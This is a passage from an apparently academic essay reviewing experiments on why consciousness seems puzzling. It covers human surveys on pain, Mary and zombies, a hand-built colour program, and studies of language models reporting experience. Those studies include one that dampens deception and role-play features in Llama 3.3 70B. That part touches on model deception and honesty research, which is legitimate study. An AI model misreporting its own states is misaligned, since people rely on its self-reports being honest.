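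This fits theories that attribute the puzzlement to private access better than theories that attribute it to the brain seeming too complicated. However, people also doubted that science could explain things that seemed to make humans exceptional or to involve conscious will. Someone might doubt that science could explain love because an explanation seems to diminish it, yet find nothing mysterious about the look of a red wall.

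The correlations also show only which items people thought harder to explain than others. In a later study with 92 items, the average rating was 4.76 out of 7, which leans towards thinking that science could explain them. A further 299 students at Berkeley gave an average of 4.83, and those who had taken more psychology courses answered much like the rest. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) therefore doubt that such results reveal a widespread belief in a hard problem.

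### Pain and water

Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, asked people about the comparison between pain and water that Kripke and Levine had made famous. In the first of four online studies, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a brain region called the dorsal posterior insula, and that the location of this activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read about the chemistry of water. They then rated, from 1 to 6, whether the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and whether the feeling of pain "is just" that activity, and answered matching questions about water and H₂O.

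If people have the intuitions Levine described, they should accept the claims about water much more readily than those about pain. The average rating for explanation was 4.38 for both pain and water. For identity it was 4.33 for pain and 4.59 for water, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About four-fifths of participants agreed with each claim about pain. A second study with 64 people varied how much science they read beforehand, which made no significant difference. Participants in that study did accept the claims about water more readily, but 81% still agreed that brain activity explains pain and 77% that pain is just brain activity.

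Díaz then tried to prompt the intuition. Another 60 people read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that people have debated the relationship between them for centuries. Agreement fell to 47% for explanation and 57% for identity. Of the 26 people who rejected the identity, 15 gave reasons such as pain being more than neural activity, and 15 said the science was too undeveloped, with four people giving both kinds of reason. These counts are rough because the people who classified the answers often disagreed.

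In the last study, 119 people rated four statements, two of which explicitly described a gap between pain and brain activity. On the combined scale, 41% leaned towards a problem intuition and 48% leaned against. Chalmers had expected these intuitions mainly among reflective people in contemporary Western cultures, so Díaz also gave participants short puzzles that measure reflection. Neither reflection nor a habit of examining one's feelings made a clear difference. But people who thought the science in the text was good or complete had weaker problem intuitions.

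Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are uncommon, that they come from doubts about the science, and that there is probably no hard problem. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good for unprompted intuitions, though 41% is a large minority. The second is less secure. Someone who thinks that no brain scan could explain pain will naturally call a report based on brain scans incomplete, so the intuition may cause the doubt. Díaz checked whether a habit of examining feelings explained the link between doubt and intuition, and it didn't. But the questionnaire asked about things like whether it is essential to be in touch with one's emotions, which has little to do with noticing that a pain throbs. The third conclusion is open to all the objections to debunking arguments, and it also depends on the first two being true of philosophers.

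### How wording can create or hide the intuition

Agreement that brain activity explains pain fell from 81% to 47% when Díaz changed the text. The drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither text is neutral, though. Readers may agree that activity in the insula explains a pain because they have just read that it "determines" how the pain feels, or become cautious because they have just read that the question has been controversial for centuries.

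"Fully explains" is also ambiguous. A doctor might say that a trapped nerve fully explains a patient's pain, meaning that no other injury is involved, without explaining why a trapped nerve should hurt. To test for Levine's intuition, researchers would have to ask participants whether someone who knew everything about the insula could still sensibly wonder why its activity feels the way it does, and then check that the participants understood the question.

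The same problem affects an earlier experiment by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, who asked philosophers and non-philosophers about a robot. Most philosophers denied that it could see red or feel pain. The non-philosophers also tended to deny that it felt pain, but generally agreed that it saw red. Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people lack the philosopher's concept of phenomenal consciousness, which covers both states. Sytsma and Ozdemir extended the experiment across cultures and argue that the results cast doubt on how widely people share the sense that consciousness poses a problem. *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses* (Ozdemir, 2022) has a broader target, the intuitions that opponents of physicalism rely on to establish both that phenomenal consciousness exists and that it creates a gap in explanation.

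But "the robot sees red" may mean only that the robot detects red things, and a philosopher could agree with that. Chalmers thinks people do have the concept, and that "feeling pain" brings it to mind more reliably than "seeing red" or even "experiencing red". If he is right, the robot experiment can't show whether people lack the concept or just didn't use it.

Wording can also make an intuition look stronger than it is. Eugen Fischer and Sytsma, whose paper is discussed in *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma’s “Zombie Intuitions”*, studied the automatic inferences people make from words with several meanings. A philosopher can stipulate that a zombie walks, talks and reasons exactly as we do, but readers may still draw conclusions from the more familiar meaning, the mindless corpses in films. They might then find it easy to imagine a zombie without experience partly because they are imagining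 a creature without much of a mind. One way to test this is to describe the same being as a "physical duplicate" and see whether fewer people think it could lack experience.

The answer options in a study can affect what people report about their experience. In blindsight experiments, patients who can answer only "seen" or "not seen" often say they saw nothing. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, review studies in which blindsight seemed to disappear when patients could also report a weak or almost clear experience. They think researchers have overestimated unconscious perception, though they don't rule it out. A survey that asks people to agree or disagree that pain is brain activity could similarly miss someone who agrees but still finds this hard to understand.

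### Berent's explanation

The psychologist Iris Berent accepts that people have strong intuitions about consciousness, but attributes them to two general biases. Intuitive dualism is the unspoken assumption that minds are ethereal and separate from bodies. Essentialism is the assumption that living things have a hidden essence, which people tend to locate in the body. *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023) uses these biases to explain why Mary's seeing red seems so important. People think a change is transformative if it affects someone's essence. Because we see with our eyes, seeing seems bodily enough to do that, whereas Mary's earlier knowledge of colour science seems ethereal.

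If this explanation is right, people should find Mary's new experience transformative because it seems physical. Berent takes her opponents to predict that it seems transformative because it seems non-physical. She asked people how transformative various experiences were and whether each would show up in a brain scan.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Which seemed transformative? |
|---|---|---|---|
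| 1 | 25 | Mary sees a red rose; a billiards player learns the laws of motion | Only Mary's experience |
| 2 | 57 | Mary sees the rose; a painter learns the science of colour | Only Mary's experience |
| 3 | 29 | Mary sees the rose clearly; it appears too briefly for her to notice | Only the clear view |
| 4 | 56 | The same as in experiment 3, with tests of dualism | Only the clear view |
| 5 | 28 | The cases from experiment 1; two matching AI systems | Only Mary's experience |

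In the first two experiments, participants thought seeing the rose was more likely to show up in Mary's brain than her years of study were. People who were more confident that seeing the rose would show up also tended to find it more transformative, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.63 across the first four experiments. The third experiment, in which Mary's eyes receive light from the rose in both conditions, makes it unlikely that participants were thinking only of her eyes.

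However, a dualist can accept these results. Chalmers proposes laws connecting experiences to brain processes, so he would also expect Mary's experience to show up in a scan. People can believe that an experience involves a change in the brain without believing that it *is* that change. Berent acknowledges that her predictions for the opposing view add assumptions that Chalmers never made. The experiments also did not test whether people think Mary learns a new fact, which Jackson's argument requires.

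The comparison with belief is also a problem for Berent's theory. In the fourth experiment, people thought that traits such as knowledge were less likely than other mental traits to pass to a replica of someone's body, and more likely to survive death. If this kind of dualism caused the hard problem, Bob's belief about Canberra should seem harder to explain physically than his pain, but philosophers report the opposite. Berent's theory may well explain why Mary's first sight of red seems to matter so much, but it doesn't explain why sensations in particular seem to resist physical explanation.

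Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”*, also suggests that people thinking about a zombie compare consciousness with a body, which makes it seem ethereal, while people thinking about Mary compare seeing with knowing, which makes seeing seem bodily. Berent argues that if intuition revealed what consciousness is, it wouldn't change with the comparison. This would be a good objection to anyone who relies on the sense that intuition reveals what consciousness is, but the experiments tested only intuitions about Mary, so it is still a hypothesis that intuition changes in this way.

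### Dualism without belief in dualism

*Are You a Closet Dualist?* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2025) tested for dualism using reaction times instead of stated opinions. A word such as "hand" or "idea" appeared on a screen below a pair of labels, such as "body" and "object", and participants pressed one key if the word fitted either label and another if it fitted neither. People usually do this faster when they already associate the two labels. In the first experiment, 32 students recognised body words faster when the other label was "object" than when it was "stuff" (things like water and sand). The choice between "object" and "stuff" made no difference for mind words. In later experiments, people responded to mind words more readily when the other label was "airy" than when it was "solid", even if they had said they rejected dualism.

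This fits Papineau's description of himself as a convinced physicalist who still finds dualism intuitive. But the mind words in the first experiment were "knowledge", "belief", "ideas" and "thoughts", which again are not the states philosophers find most puzzling. The second experiment, though, used emotions and found the same pattern. The association with air might also come from the way English speakers talk about thoughts.

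Berent and Sansiveri cite other studies that found people separating minds from bodies in small-scale societies and in early childhood, so the habit probably does not come only from Western philosophy. Other research suggests that this dualism is weaker in autistic people, that it is weaker in men than in women, and that its strength is related to how well someone reads other people's minds. Kammerer would expect such a link, because he thinks we use the same innate theory to understand other people and to introspect.

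Still, intuitive dualism and the sense of a hard problem are different. A person who believes in souls may not find consciousness mysterious, because having a soul seems to explain it. A more direct test would give the same people Díaz's questions and a test of mindreading, preferably in several cultures, since Berent's experiments on Mary used only Western participants.

The human studies suggest that many people separate mind from body without much reflection, but that fewer conclude that the brain can't explain pain. So a mechanism common to all human brains may be only part of the cause. Perhaps it produces a weak disposition to find experience puzzling, which arguments about Mary and zombies strengthen. We can't tell from the surveys whether this is right or the arguments create the puzzlement themselves, because nobody can find adults who have never heard others talk about their minds.

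### What went into the machine

Shlegeris's colour program is appealing mainly because engineers can control what a machine learns. We can trace each of the program's judgements to axioms that Shlegeris wrote by hand. The program accepts a statement if denying that statement would contradict the axioms, and treats a statement as possible if it contradicts none of them. Shlegeris also chose which questions to ask the program.

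The program's conclusion that inverted spectra are possible is still informative, because it follows from a limit on access that a brain could plausibly share. Its conclusion that it can't be wrong about its own experiences is less informative, because it depends on a theory of illusion that a person wrote to produce that result. To explain human intuitions that way, we would need to know why a brain would contain such a theory.

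### Language models that describe experience

Large language models, by contrast, talk fluently about consciousness without anyone having written axioms for it, but it is very difficult to find out why they say what they say.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told each model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model replied, they asked it what, if anything, was "the direct subjective experience" at that point. Another language model judged whether the answer described an experience. They ran this test 50 times with each model.

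Gemini 2.0 Flash described an experience in 66% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%. The other five models did so every time. One of them described "a narrowing, a brightening". In three control conditions, the models wrote a history of Rome in repeated steps, generated ideas about consciousness, or went straight to the final question. Six of the models almost never described an experience in any of these conditions, but Claude 4 Opus did so in 82% of trials after writing about Rome, 22% after generating ideas about consciousness, and 100% when it went straight to the question.

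The controls make it unlikely that a repetitive task or the topic of consciousness alone was responsible. But the instruction to focus on focus differs from the controls in other ways. Unlike them, it included a request to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", and a model's typical denial, which explains that AI language models have no subjective experience, is close to such an explanation. The instruction also reads like guidance for meditation, and people who write about attending to their own attention usually go on to describe what it is like. A better control would keep the restriction and the meditative style but direct attention to something else, such as a candle flame.

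It is also unclear how much self-reference the instruction added, because any model of this kind takes its own earlier words as input when it produces new ones, even when it writes about Rome. Claude 4 Opus's answers when given only the question suggest that such reports don't require the instruction.

To test whether the models were just playing a role, Berg and colleagues used a method that separates a model's internal activity into features, which researchers can label and then strengthen or weaken. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, they picked out features related to deception and role-play. When asked whether it was conscious, the model nearly always said yes if they had weakened these features, and much less often if they had strengthened them.

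This is evidence against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, which predicts the opposite. But companies often train models to deny being conscious, and weakening the features may have interfered with the effects of that training. Even a model that was being as honest as it could might still be wrong, just as someone can sincerely repeat a rumour without knowing whether it is true.

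### Why human text gets in the way

Language models learn from human writing, in which nearly every narrator has experiences and some complain that science can't explain them. A model could learn to continue such writing without representing itself. Berg and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and others, in which models with 52 billion parameters gave answers that agreed with the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness" with 90 to 95% consistency. These included models trained only to predict text.

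A self-model might also contribute to a language model's output. In another study that Berg and colleagues describe, Jack Lindsey inserted known concepts into models' internal activity and found that the models could sometimes detect and report the change. At least some of their reports therefore depend on their internal activity. This method could help show which internal states influence a report of experience. But it could not show that a model would have developed the idea of experience by itself, because the model had already learned that idea from human writing.

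The models in Berg's main experiment also described experiences without saying that these were hard to explain, so by Chalmers's distinction they reported experience but did not express a problem intuition. Asking them about the hard problem would not help show whether they have that intuition, because they were trained on philosophers' answers.

### A decisive experiment

A better test would use a system that had never encountered discussion of consciousness. Removing the word "consciousness" from the text it learns from wouldn't be enough, because "feel", "seem" and "hurt" carry much of the same information, as does almost any novel. It would be safer to raise robots in a simple artificial world and let them develop a language for finding objects and working together. They would need to tell one another what they had seen and how sure they were, but no human would describe to them what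 seeing is like.

The designers would also have to specify the robots' self-model and vary it. Each proposed mechanism predicts that a particular change will remove a particular puzzle:

| Proposed source of the puzzle | Change to the robot | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Simple codes for colours | It can read the wavelengths behind each code | It no longer thinks that another robot's red could be its green |
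| Schwarz's tags | It stores descriptions of its camera signals instead | It no longer thinks that all the physical facts could leave a tag undecided |
| An attention schema | It loses its model of attention but keeps its colour codes | It still reports the apple, but not an intangible awareness of it |
| Kammerer's theory of appearance | It loses the rule that appearances work by resemblance | It can make sense of only seeming to have an experience |
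| A desire to be understood | It grows up without other robots | It doesn't complain that explanations of its states leave something out |

The researchers would need to write down these predictions in advance and ask questions that don't suggest the answer. They could give a robot a complete description of its circuits, then ask whether it still had anything to find out about its state when it sees red and whether a robot with identical circuits could differ from it in any way. They would also need to ask the same questions about its beliefs and its gripper. If it gave the same answers about those as about seeing red, it would not have reproduced the difference between sensations and beliefs that has caused trouble for many theories.

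The most important result would be a robot that went from saying "I don't know what red consists of" to saying "red doesn't consist of anything physical", without a rule that made it treat its self-model as complete. Shlegeris's program never took that step. If a robot failed to take it, the result would be harder to interpret, because the robot might not be clever enough. Researchers could check this by giving it equally abstract questions about an ordinary machine. If clever robots built with each of the proposed self-models still showed no puzzlement, that would count against these solutions to the meta-problem and give some support to realists who doubt that any topic-neutral explanation will work.

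A positive result would establish that a known mechanism can produce problem intuitions without human culture or any mention of experience in the design. To show that our own intuitions arise in the same way, researchers would also need to find the mechanism in human brains and show that differences in it predict who is puzzled and by what.

Even then, philosophers would disagree about what the robot's reports showed. An illusionist would say that the robot had come to believe it has felt qualities, which neither it nor we have. A physicalist who identifies experience with a functional state could reply that the robot might really have experiences and be wrong only in thinking that they aren't physical. Chalmers could accept the whole explanation of the robot's words and still ask whether there is anything it is like to be the robot. The experiment can't settle the disagreement, because its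 only data are what the robot says and how its circuits produce those words, and all three agree about those.
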